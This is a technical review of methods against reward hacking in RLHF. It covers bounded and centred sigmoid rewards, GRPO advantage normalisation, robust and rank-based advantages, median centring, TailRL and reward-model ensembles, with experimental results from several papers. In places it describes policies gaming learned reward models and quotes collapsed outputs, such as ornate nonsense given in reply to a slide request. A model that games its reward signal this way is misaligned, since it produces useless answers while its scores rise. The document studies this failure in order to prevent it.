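In the main comparison, the runs with the raw reward, standardised rewards, the running clip and the log-sigmoid all began to lose win rate once the raw reward reached about 6. With min–max scaling and the centred sigmoid, the raw reward stayed below that level for the whole epoch. This threshold applies only to this reward model.

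### Why the shape of the function mattered

Fu and colleagues also compared functions that all have an upper bound but flatten in different places. Centred versions of the sigmoid and tanh led to higher win rates than uncentred ones. One reference response was enough to get this benefit, but a sigmoid with no reference did much worse.

The deliberately bad variant, sigmoid(3(z − 3)), is the most informative case. It lies between 0 and 1, like the ordinary sigmoid, yet its win rate was lower early in training and reward hacking appeared later. Fu and colleagues attribute this to its weak initial slope and abrupt levelling off. Its slope at high rewards probably mattered too. Raising the centred reward z from 3 to 4 adds 0.45 to the reward under this function, but only 0.03 under the ordinary sigmoid. The policy therefore had a strong incentive to reach high scores, even though its reward could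 never exceed 1.

A theorem in the same paper offers another reason to choose the sigmoid. Suppose a random judge compares each response with the reference and gives a reward of 1 with probability sigmoid(z), and 0 otherwise. Replacing this random reward with its expected value, sigmoid(z), keeps the average gradient the same and gives the lowest variance of any reward with that average. The theorem is correct, but it compares only rewards that have the same expected value for every response. The raw reward, tanh and the clips have different expected values, so the theorem does not show that the sigmoid is less noisy than they are.

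### Results after one epoch

The table gives length-controlled win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, again with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest win rate on the 256 test prompts.

| Reward used in training | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 69.4% |
| Min–max scaling | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Averaged reward model | 60.7% | 70.0% |
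| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Standardised | 0.03% | 69.9% |
| Clip at μ ± s | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Reward model trained with a penalty on large scores | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Reward model with a separate output for length | 0.0% | 69.0% |

The averaged reward model is a single network whose weights are the mean of five separately trained reward models' weights. The methods in the last two rows also change the reward model instead of shaping its output.

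A win rate near zero means that the starting model's answer was almost always better. After one epoch with the raw reward, the policy responded to a request for presentation slides on chip design with "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads" and continued in the same style. The failure was less bizarre on Anthropic's dialogue data, where the policy responded to a request to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas by first praising beaches and resorts.

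The running clip did no better than the raw reward, probably because its limits rise with the policy's scores. Standardised rewards share this weakness. Moving limits could also explain why the tight clip in Zheng and colleagues' experiments gave only temporary stability, since they also standardised rewards with running statistics. The benefit of fixed ceilings fits this explanation, but the explanation remains an inference because the comparison did not include the running clip with its limits frozen.

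Moving limits cannot explain everything, because min–max scaling also has them and still came second at the last checkpoint. The KL penalty may explain why it did well. If the lowest and highest rewards so far were −10 and 10, min–max scaling would divide every reward by 20. A KL coefficient of 0.005 would then restrain the policy as much as a coefficient of 0.1 with the raw reward, and 0.1 is the value that helped in the test without a bound. Standardising would strengthen the penalty much less, since it divides by the standard deviation instead of the full range.

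The sigmoid also strengthens the relative penalty. Evaluating a raw-reward run with a coefficient of 0.1 on the same benchmark would show how much of the gap between 0.1% and 70.8% depends on the bound.

The penalty on large scores limits the reward model differently, by adding 0.005 times the square of each score to its training loss. This discourages extreme values on the training responses, but the run still ended at zero. Keeping scores small on familiar text evidently did not stop the policy from finding new text to exploit. A ceiling applied after scoring would limit the reward on any text, including new text.

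A difference in method could explain why the log-sigmoid beat the raw reward in the earlier experiments of Wang and colleagues but not in those of Fu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far from the reference model, while Fu and colleagues compared policies after equal amounts of training. A log-sigmoid policy could be better at each distance and still end up worse because it kept moving away from the reference model. Fu and colleagues set the log-sigmoid's reference reward to the 85th percentile of a normal distribution fitted to the reference scores. This puts the bend in the curve at a higher reward than using the average reference score would, so saturation starts later.

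### Best and last checkpoints

All nine methods scored between 69.0% and 72.2% at their best checkpoints. The centred sigmoid fell from first place to seventh, and the log-sigmoid rose to first.

Even this order is weak evidence, because the nine best-checkpoint scores have a standard deviation of about 1.0 point, slightly less than the 1.24 points that Lambert cites for repeated evaluations on another version of the test. The sigmoid run's best checkpoint also scored 1.4 points below its last one, which can happen because Fu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint on one set of prompts and tested it on another. On MT-Bench, which rates two-turn conversations from 0 to 10, the best checkpoints of the raw and sigmoid runs scored 4.94 and 4.93.

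Fu and colleagues acknowledge this result, writing in a January 2026 version that their method "does not improve peak performance". The November revision also describes its effect on peak quality as limited. They argue that the method is valuable because it lengthens the period in which a team can stop training and still have a good model. They also expect reward hacking to appear under any of these rewards if training continues for long enough.

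The sigmoid kept its high win rate when training continued for a second epoch, while min–max scaling and the averaged reward model lost theirs. It also kept a high win rate over one epoch of training Gemma2-2B on the Anthropic dialogue data.

A longer stopping period is more useful when evaluation is expensive. Judging ten checkpoints on 256 prompts in both orders takes 5,120 judgements per run. A language model can do that cheaply, and a team that already evaluates this way could have kept an equally good checkpoint from the raw-reward run. Human judges are much more expensive, so a team that relies on them may test only a few checkpoints and could miss a short peak.

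The equal peaks also bear on Fu and colleagues' view that large rewards cause failures by destabilising the critic. If noisy updates had seriously hindered learning from the start, the raw-reward run should have peaked lower than the sigmoid run. Instead, it reached the same quality, which then fell while its raw reward kept rising, the pattern of reward hacking. Critic noise may have sped up the decline, but these runs do not separate the two effects.

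### Scores above 0.8

Fu and colleagues also checked whether the sigmoid reward accurately estimates the probability of beating the reference. They plotted this preference score against the win rate assigned by DeepSeek-V3, the judge. If the reward model and the judge had the same preferences, a score of 0.7 would correspond to a win rate of 70%.

For the methods that shape the reward, the preference score and the win rate agreed well up to a preference score of about 0.8. Beyond that, the win rate dropped suddenly while the reward model's confidence kept growing. The sigmoid run was less prone to this drop because it kept the preference score down. When researchers changed the reward model itself, its scores did not track the win rate even at low values.

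This result supports limiting high rewards, but it suggests that the sigmoid's limit is rather loose. For a single response, a preference score of 0.8 corresponds to a centred reward of 1.39, where the sigmoid's slope is still 0.16, almost two-thirds of its maximum. Moving a response from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the reward half as much as moving it from 0.5 to 0.8, even though the higher score may no longer reflect a real improvement. Capping the reward at a preference score of 0.8 would remove this incentive but might also prevent some real improvements.

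A team could also use the preference score as a warning sign. It can compute the average score on held-out prompts without a judge and look more closely at the samples once that average approaches 0.8. This threshold comes from one family of reward models, so the team would need to check it against judged quality for its own reward model.

### Four base models and three algorithms

The November revision extends the comparison to four base models trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data about helpful and harmless answers. Fu and colleagues trained them with PPO, GRPO and A2C (Advantage Actor–Critic). Like PPO, A2C uses a critic and multiplies each token's gradient by the advantage, but it lacks PPO's clipped probability ratio. This implementation also has no replay buffer and doesn't clip the critic's loss. The A2C runs therefore test whether the benefit of a bounded reward depends on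 PPO's safeguards.

As a reference, they included DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which skips reinforcement learning. DPO trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses by minimising

−log sigmoid(β × [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give each response. The formula is the Bradley–Terry loss with β times the log-ratio in place of a reward. DPO needs no reward model, no critic and no new responses during training.

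The clearest benefit was again avoiding collapse. PPO with the raw reward failed on three of the four base models. The sigmoid prevented collapses under PPO, A2C and GRPO, so its effect does not depend on PPO's clipping or on a particular model family.

The sigmoid did not help in every experiment. With GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, it reached a win rate of 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the raw reward. With 256 test prompts, this difference has a standard error of about 3.4 points if the two results are independent, so it is too small to show that the sigmoid did harm. Small advantages for the sigmoid call for the same caution, since a single win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, but the collapses are many times larger than the noise.

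DPO performed better in some cases, so a team choosing a training method should compare a bounded reward with DPO as well as with the collapsed PPO run. Stabilising PPO is most valuable when a team has another reason to use it, such as wanting the policy to learn from its own new responses.

Apart from a human check in the revised paper, the win rates come from language-model judges. A judge can share biases with the reward model, such as favouring confident or detailed answers, and would then miss some reward hacking. But it is very unlikely to rate the nonsense from the worst runs as good, so the judges are more reliable for detecting collapses than for measuring differences of a few points between working policies.

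The GRPO results also complicate the critic-based explanation. In the earlier experiments with Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback, GRPO showed no reward hacking. Its win rate fell slightly late in training, but so did the raw reward, and the sigmoid did only slightly better than the raw reward. Fu and colleagues attributed this stability to the absence of a critic. The later collapses under GRPO show that removing the critic is not always enough to keep training stable. GRPO also differs from PPO in how it scales rewards and applies the KL penalty, so the first comparison could not isolate the critic's role.

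### A test by another research group

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (*GEOALIGN*, 2026) used the centred sigmoid as a baseline for their own method, which replaces responses that would push the policy in an unusual direction. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, so their results are not a replication of the PPO experiments. For dialogue, they used HH-RLHF prompts, the existing reward model ArmoRM and groups of eight responses. A language model scored the results from 0 to 1. For mathematics, a program gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise.

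| Task and model | Plain GRPO | GRPO with centred sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue score, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.835 | 0.849 |
| Dialogue score, 4 billion parameters | 0.867 | 0.876 |
| Mathematics accuracy, 1.7 billion parameters | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Mathematics accuracy, 4 billion parameters | 54.8% | 55.0% |

The mathematics rows are useful mainly as a measure of noise. When a reward has only two possible values, a sigmoid maps them to two other values, and group normalisation then gives the same advantages as it would without the sigmoid. Plain GRPO and the sigmoid version should therefore train identically, apart from random variation and small implementation details. The differences of −0.5 and +0.2 points show how much two such runs can differ.

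The dialogue gains of 1.4 and 0.9 points may have a similar explanation. The smaller model's average ArmoRM score was 0.051 before training and 0.084 after plain GRPO, and the sigmoid is almost a straight line for numbers this small. Even at a centred reward of 0.5, about 15 times the average gain, the sigmoid gives 0.622, while a straight line with the same slope at zero gives 0.625. Group normalisation removes the effect of any straight-line transformation. Unless the implementation enlarged the scores before applying the sigmoid, plain GRPO and the sigmoid version were nearly the same in this test too, and saturation had almost no effect. Zhou, Ling and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds for plain GRPO and their own method, but not for the sigmoid, so the random variation in its dialogue score is unknown.

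They also corrupted some of the dialogue rewards. A response that scored below its group's average received the group's highest reward, and one above the average received the lowest. With 5% of rewards corrupted, the final ArmoRM score fell by 0.0013 for plain GRPO and by 0.0017 for the sigmoid. With 10% corrupted, it fell by 0.0031 and 0.0027 respectively. Neither method was consistently more robust. The false rewards stayed within the range of genuine scores for the same prompt, so there were no extreme values for a bound to remove.

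## Analyses and experiments with group-normalised rewards

GRPO has no critic that an extreme reward could distort. It also scales each reward by dividing by its group's standard deviation, so a very large reward increases both the numerator and the divisor. This limits every advantage, whatever the reward model outputs. But an extreme reward can still disrupt what the policy learns from the rest of the group, and very small rewards can become large advantages.

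### The limit on a single advantage

The advantages of G responses to one prompt add up to 0, and their squares add up to G (or slightly less, because of the small constant in the denominator). If one advantage is a, the other G − 1 must add up to −a. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and it is then a²/(G − 1). Therefore

a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G

and a cannot exceed √(G − 1) in size. The limit is 2.65 for eight responses and 3.87 for sixteen.

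An advantage reaches this limit only if all the other responses share the same advantage, −1/√(G − 1). One extreme reward pushes the group towards exactly that state, as Li, Tian and colleagues prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. If one reward rises by Δ, the group mean rises by Δ/G, and for large Δ the standard deviation grows in proportion to Δ. The difference between the advantages of two other responses i and k is

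(r(i) − r(k)) / group standard deviation

The numerator stays the same while the denominator grows, so the difference shrinks towards zero. The policy then learns that the extreme response beat the others, but almost nothing about which of the others were better.

### Eight rewards and the order of operations

Suppose eight responses have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 30. Their mean is 4.31 and their standard deviation is 9.71. The outlier gets an advantage of 2.64, and the other seven get advantages between −0.42 and −0.33. Without the outlier, those seven advantages would have ranged from −1.54 to 1.59, and the update would have made the response that scored 1.1 more probable. With the outlier, the update makes that response less probable, almost as strongly as the one that scored 0.2.

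Some training code, including that of one released model, applies tanh to the standardised advantages. In this group, tanh reduces the outlier's advantage to 0.99, but the other seven stay between −0.40 and −0.32. Dividing by the large standard deviation has already squeezed them into a narrow range, and tanh is nearly linear there, so it does not spread them out.

Applying a sigmoid before standardising works much better. With a reference of 0.5, sigmoid(r − 0.5) turns the seven ordinary rewards into values from 0.43 to 0.65 and the outlier into 1.00. After standardising, the seven range from −1.00 to 0.31, while the outlier gets 2.43. The responses with rewards of 0.9 and 1.1 now have positive advantages.

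This depends on the reward model's units. If the seven ordinary rewards were ten times closer to 0.5, the sigmoid would still put the outlier half a unit above them, and the standardised values of those seven would span only 0.14 instead of 1.3. A sigmoid therefore protects the differences within a group only if they are not tiny compared with the width of the sigmoid's steep region.

### A robust centre with bounded distances

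Li and colleagues show that replacing the group mean with a centre that outliers barely affect is not enough. In the eight-reward group, a robust centre of the kind they use is about 0.80, but the root-mean-square distance from it is still 10.3. Dividing by that distance leaves the seven ordinary advantages between −0.06 and 0.03, no further apart than before.

The problem is general. If the divisor stays small, the outlier's advantage can grow without limit. If the divisor grows with the outlier, the other advantages shrink to nothing. Li and colleagues avoid both outcomes by also transforming each response's distance u from the robust centre:

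u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

The result is close to u for small distances and never exceeds κ in size. The function changes an ordinary distance by at most |u|³/(2κ²), so with κ = 1, a distance of 0.3 changes by less than 0.014. They then divide the transformed distances by their root mean square. With κ = 1, the seven ordinary advantages range from −1.15 to 0.63, and the outlier's advantage is 2.22.

For larger groups, the method divides the responses into blocks, finds a robust centre for each block and combines the centres. It needs at least nine responses for a worst-case guarantee against one fully corrupted block plus one corrupted score in each of the other blocks.

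Li and colleagues tested the calculation on stored scores from InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, a small learned reward model. They took 5,000 groups of 16 responses and shifted one score at a time. The largest shift was about 19 points, while the typical standard deviation within a group was 0.165. At that shift, ordinary normalisation kept 3.6% of the original contrast between the other responses, and the robust centre alone kept 3.5%. Adding the bounded distances raised this to 52%. With a shift a quarter as large, ordinary normalisation kept 14.5% and the bounded version kept 53%.

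The bounded version still loses about half the contrast because κ = 1 is large for these groups. The outlier's transformed distance is close to 1, about six times the typical distance of an ordinary response. With κ = 0.3, the divisor would grow by about 10% instead of nearly doubling, but the transform would also compress ordinary differences more.

The shifts were artificial and nobody trained a policy on the altered scores, so the test shows how outliers affect advantages but does not measure how often they occur or how much they harm a model. Kwa and colleagues found that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary responses, which suggests that shifts this large are rare, at least early in training.

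### Training results for the robust method

The full method, RoVR-GSPO, modifies GSPO, which is related to GRPO but uses one probability ratio for a whole response instead of one for each token. RoVR-GSPO changes the reward calculation and also replaces the average of the token-level log-ratios with a robust average. The second change is unrelated to bounding rewards.

Li and colleagues trained two models of 4 and 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using either a program or InternLM2-1.8B-Reward to score the answers. They ran each version three times and evaluated it on five mathematics tests. RoVR-GSPO had a higher mean score than GSPO in all 20 comparisons. The average gains were 2.1 and 1.3 percentage points with the program and 4.0 and 2.0 points with the reward model.

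Less than half of this improvement comes from the reward calculation alone. In an ablation with the smaller model and the learned reward, average accuracy rose by 1.0 point when only the reward calculation was changed, 2.2 points when only the probability ratios were changed, and 4.0 points when both were changed. Two-thirds of the 1.0-point gain came from AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, where accuracy rose from 8.9% to 12.2%, or one more problem solved on average. Accuracy was unchanged on one of the other tests and slightly lower on another.

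The remaining experiments used one run per method. On summaries of government reports, the larger model's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, rose from 0.552 to 0.553, and the smaller model's rose from 0.309 to 0.333. On 80 tool-use prompts, the best of four validation scores was 2.01 for RoVR-GSPO and 1.92 for GSPO. These results suggest the robust calculation does no harm but are weak evidence that outliers were limiting the original method.

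### Small bounded rewards with large advantages

Dividing by the group's standard deviation has the opposite effect when all the rewards are nearly equal. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, and a small bonus gives them rewards of 0.02, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.09. Their standard deviation is 0.025, so their advantages are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If one attempt had instead succeeded and earned a reward of 10, its advantage would be about 1.7. The policy therefore learns almost as much from a difference of a few hundredths in the bonus as from solving the task.

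Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied this problem in language-model agents that perform household tasks in a text simulator, ALFWorld, or shop in a simulated online store. These were not RLHF experiments with a learned reward model. In ALFWorld, the environment paid 10 for success and 0 for failure, and a program gave the agent an extra reward for predicting what it would observe next. If Φ(t) is the accuracy of the prediction at step t, on a scale from 0 to 1, the extra reward was

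λ × (Φ(t) − Φ(t − 1)), with λ = 0.1

When the bonus is summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving λ times the difference between the last and first accuracies. The bonus can therefore change an episode's total reward by at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

That bound did not protect training. When every attempt in a group fails and the bonus accounts for most of the remaining variation, λ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the standard deviation. Wang measured advantages between ±5 and ±9 in such groups. These exceed √(G − 1) for a group of four because the software treated each step as a separate sample and standardised up to 200 of them together. The standard deviation used there divides by n − 1, which gives a limit of about 14 for 200 samples.

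Eleven runs, across three model sizes from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, kept this reward and the ordinary normalisation throughout, and all of them collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up in predictable situations, where their predictions were almost perfect and their success rate was close to zero. As success became rarer, more groups consisted entirely of failures, which gave the bonus still more influence. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, and the largest advantages stayed about the same size.

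Removing only the division by the standard deviation did prevent the failure. With this change, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with the bonus succeeded in 51.6% of late validation episodes, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the bonus and 1.0% for the failed run. An agent with neither the bonus nor the division reached 52.6%, so the bonus gave no measurable improvement. The same change worked in a version of the shopping task, raising success from 1.0% to 59.4%, compared with a baseline of 60.4%.

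Most of these comparisons used one run per setting, but a change from near zero to about 50% is far larger than run-to-run noise. Other controls also suggest that dividing by the group's standard deviation caused the collapse. Neither PPO nor a version that standardised advantages over the whole batch collapsed with the same bonus, but another method that divided by a group's standard deviation did. Replacing the bonus with random noise of the same variance lowered success to 23.4% but did not cause complete collapse. Amplified noise was therefore harmful by itself, but total failure required a reward that the policy could learn to exploit.

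When Wang removed the division after a run had already collapsed, the repair came too late, and the agent stayed at zero success for all eleven remaining checkpoints.

### What division does to a saturated sigmoid

The same algebra applies to a learned reward model when a whole group of responses lies in the flat part of a sigmoid. Suppose four responses have centred rewards of 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6. The sigmoid maps them to nearly identical values between 0.993 and 0.996. Standardising these values gives advantages of −1.43, −0.35, 0.53 and 1.25, compared with −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 without the sigmoid.

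The sigmoid has therefore hardly reduced the incentive to raise the score further. Its main effect in GRPO is to change the relative distances between rewards in groups that mix very different scores. Fu and colleagues still found that it prevented collapses under GRPO, but saturation cannot explain this benefit as simply as it can in PPO.

Removing the division by the standard deviation would preserve the saturation, leaving all four advantages smaller than 0.002. Adding 0.05 to the standard deviation would have a similar effect, keeping them below about 0.03. Without the division, however, √(G − 1) no longer limits the advantages, so an unbounded reward could again dominate the update. Using a bounded reward and only subtracting the group mean limits large advantages while keeping small differences small.

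### Incorrect rewards within the usual range

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, studied rewards that are always 0 or 1 but sometimes wrong. If a scorer accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻, the corrected reward is

(observed reward − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

The corrected reward, averaged over the scoring errors, equals the true reward. But it is a linear function of the observed reward, so ordinary GRPO computes exactly the same advantages from either one. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimated what the standard deviation would have been without scoring errors, and divided by that instead.

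El Mansouri and colleagues deliberately corrupted rewards and found that errors can do substantial damage even without extreme values. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. With correct rewards, the model solved 52.2% of a set of mathematics problems. It solved 39.5% with ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, and only 24.9% with ρ⁺ = 0.3 and ρ⁻ = 0.4. A 3-billion-parameter model from another family lost less than two percentage points in both cases. Clipping made the updates more stable but did not correct the bias.

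The correction raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 45.2% and 31.6%. But when the error rates are the same for every prompt, the correction in Dr. GRPO only multiplies all the advantages by a constant (1.4 in the first case and 3.3 in the second). Some of the gain may therefore come from weakening the KL penalty relative to the reward.

The researchers also ran tests with learned reward models, whose scores they converted to 0 or 1. These tests help show how noisy the results are. In ordinary GRPO, the linear correction alone should make no difference because the advantages remain equivalent. Yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with another. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points over the uncorrected runs. Both gains are smaller than the 3.7-point difference between two runs with equivalent advantages, so they need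 more repetitions to be convincing.

### Replacing scores with ranks

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, sort the responses to each prompt and give them evenly spaced advantages from −2 to 2. For the response in position k from the top, the advantage is

2 − 4(k − 1)/(G − 1)

In the eight-reward group, the seven ordinary responses get advantages from −2 to 1.43, and the outlier gets 2. Choi and colleagues discard the size of the gaps between scores because preference data barely determine it.

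Unlike the mathematics studies, this one used learned reward models on open-ended tasks. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise posts and answer chat prompts, with eight responses per prompt. GPT-5 compared the outputs with those of models trained by GRPO for the same number of steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the ranked version's win rate ranged from 52% to 61% on summaries and from 46% to 59% on chat, depending on the checkpoint and sampling temperature. At the last checkpoint, it ranged from 54% to 58% on summaries and from 56% to 59% on chat. The smaller models' final win rates ranged from 49% to 58%.

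The ranked version reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. At that point, its win rate against the final GRPO model was between 50% and 53% in the main comparisons. These results are stronger evidence of faster learning than of higher final quality.

The comparison also changes the size of the updates. The average squared advantage is 1 in GRPO, but with evenly spaced ranks it is

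4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

which is 1.71 for eight responses. The advantages are therefore about 31% larger on average, which weakens the KL penalty by comparison. Choi and colleagues report that the ranked policies moved away from the reference model faster. Dividing the ranked advantages by 1.31, or comparing policies at equal KL divergence, would show how much of the benefit comes from ranking itself.

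Eight responses with rewards from 2.00 to 2.07 also get the full range of advantages from −2 to 2, even if the reward model cannot reliably distinguish them. If a worthless response gets the highest score by exploiting the reward model, it still gets the largest advantage. Ranking limits how much that response affects one update, but training still makes such responses more likely.

### Median centring for small groups

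*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) addresses groups of only two to four responses, which researchers use when computing power is scarce. In a small group, one unusually high reward can lift the group mean above the reward of a response that is better than the policy's true average. That response then gets a negative advantage, and training discourages it. This happens to the responses with rewards of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 in the eight-reward example.

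To measure such errors, Kim generated 128 responses per prompt, used their mean reward to determine the correct sign of each advantage, and then drew small subsets of the responses. Sign errors were most common in the smallest subsets, and using the median instead of the mean reduced them. In a separate experiment, reversing the signs of randomly chosen advantages lowered the final accuracy, and more reversals lowered it further.

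MC-GRPO generates an extra response so that the group has an odd number of responses. It subtracts the median reward from each reward and divides the result by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the rewards from their median. The response with the median reward has an advantage of zero, so the trainer can omit it from the update.

The gains were largest where sign errors were most common. Across five combinations of model and mathematics test, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points when the update used two responses per prompt, by 2.2 to 2.7 points when it used four, and by 0.02 to 2.6 points when it used eight. Training took 6% to 26% longer because of the extra responses.

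Extra sampling alone does not seem to explain MC-GRPO's improvement. In a control that used four responses in the update, Kim generated a fifth, kept the ordinary mean and standard deviation, and discarded the response with the smallest advantage. The control reached 80.4% on school mathematics problems, compared with 81.3% for ordinary GRPO and 84.0% for MC-GRPO. The control for two responses is less clear because the paper describes the same MC-GRPO result of 83.5% once as using three responses and once as using four.

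Dividing by a robust measure of spread removes the limit on the outlier's advantage. In the eight-reward group, the median is 0.7 and the median absolute deviation is 0.25, so the seven ordinary advantages range from −2.0 to 1.6, while the outlier's is 117. The problem can also occur with simple correctness rewards. If three answers score 0, 0 and 2, the median absolute deviation is zero, and only the small constant in the denominator keeps the last answer's advantage finite. With a constant of 0.0001, that advantage would be 20,000. Unless the constant is large, training would need another safeguard, such as clipping the advantages or the gradient.

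The table compares the calculations for four of the eight responses. The median row uses all eight rewards, although MC-GRPO would use an odd number.

| Calculation | Reward 0.2 | Reward 0.6 | Reward 1.1 | Reward 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | −4.11 | −3.71 | −3.21 | 25.69 |
| Standardise | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.33 | 2.64 |
| Standardise, then tanh | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.32 | 0.99 |
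| Sigmoid centred at 0.5, then standardise | −1.00 | −0.41 | 0.31 | 2.43 |
| Robust centre only | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 2.83 |
| Robust centre and bounded distances | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.63 | 2.22 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | −2.00 | −0.29 | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| Median and median absolute deviation | −2.0 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 117 |

Kim tested only mathematics rewards computed by a program and cautions that the benefit may not carry over to learned reward models. A score like 30 is most plausible with learned reward models, and the missing limit matters most there.

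### When rare high rewards deserve more weight

All these methods treat an unusually high reward as a possible error, but if the score is accurate, the response that earned it may be the most useful one in the batch. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* for giving such responses more weight than ordinary training does.

Their method, TailRL, considers every possible threshold t and the probability that the policy's reward exceeds it. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward is the area under this curve of probabilities. TailRL maximises the area under its logarithm:

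∫ log P(reward > t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

Taking the logarithm divides each threshold's contribution to the gradient by the probability of exceeding it. A threshold that the policy exceeds 1% of the time therefore gets 100 times the weight it has in ordinary training, although the factor cannot be larger than the number of responses. A sigmoid centred on a reference instead weights each threshold by the sigmoid's slope at that point, so high thresholds get little weight.

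To calculate the weights from a group, TailRL divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the responses that exceed it. Suppose four responses score 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. Subtracting the mean reward gives advantages of −0.4, 0, 0 and 0.4. TailRL gives −0.20, −0.07, −0.07 and 0.33. The best response affects the update more than the worst one, and the update slightly discourages the two average responses.

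In the clearest test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrote C++ programs to make them faster. Its reward was the speed-up, or 0 if the new program gave wrong results, so copying the original guaranteed a reward of about 1. Before training, only 2.1% of the model's attempts were both correct and faster. With both GRPO and RLOO, another method without a critic, the model learned to copy. More than 98% of its programs were then correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was on average no faster than the original, with speed ratios of 0.98 and 0.96.

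TailRL produced fewer correct programs, but the best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast on average. Its average training reward also rose to 2.92, so the gain was not limited to users who sample many attempts. Ramasubramanian and colleagues ran each method three times and note that TailRL was still improving when training stopped.

In a maze task, TailRL learned reliably from models that initially found the shortest path in as few as 0.01% of attempts, whereas GRPO and RLOO did not. The three methods performed similarly when the initial model succeeded more often. On a test of clicking the right element in a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO had similar accuracy with one attempt, but a 3-billion-parameter model trained with TailRL needed only 8 attempts to match the success rate that RLOO reached with 1,024.

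In all these tasks, the reward came from measuring the result, for example by running the program or checking the location of a click, so a very high score usually meant a very good response. With a learned reward model, a rare high score is more likely to be an error, and TailRL would amplify the error. For the eight-reward group, TailRL gives the outlier an advantage of 25.4 and the other seven rewards advantages between −3.7 and −3.5. Whether to flatten the top of the reward scale or emphasise it therefore depends on how well the highest scores predict real quality. A team can check this before choosing a function by having independent judges assess the highest-scoring responses.

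## Experiments that average the reward or spread it over tokens

A bound reduces every score above some level, whether the score is right or wrong. Scoring each response with several reward models can help identify the wrong scores, because the models may disagree about those responses.

### Averaging over several reward models

Suppose each of k reward models makes an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two models have correlation c. The variance of their average error is

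σ² × (c + (1 − c)/k)

Adding models shrinks (1 − c)/k towards zero but leaves c unchanged. With five models, the standard deviation falls to 0.45σ if the errors are independent, but only to 0.77σ if their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models cannot bring it below 0.71σ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for policies: as the ensemble grows, the trained policy converges to the one that suits the models' average reward, including any bias they share.

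An average is not a bound either. If four models give a response a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 30, the average is 6.8. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, also tried two more cautious rules. One takes the minimum, which is 1 here. The other penalises disagreement:

mean − λ × variance

With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best when they selected among many responses, the result here is −60.5, so the rule can turn one false high score into an extreme low score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, subtract the standard deviation instead, which gives −4.8. They also point out that minimums and medians are meaningless if each model adds its own arbitrary constant to a prompt's scores, so they train the models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

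Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the final policy. Their ensemble had five 44-million-parameter models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved the gold score by up to about 30% over a single model, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With wrong labels, optimising the plain average eventually lowered the gold score, but the two cautious rules avoided this. Under PPO, the cautious rules still needed a KL coefficient of 0.01 to prevent reward hacking, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

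Reward models that start from the same pretrained network tend to share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but two models with different pretraining ranked a different response first out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than single models. All the models still shared some errors. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote too little, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

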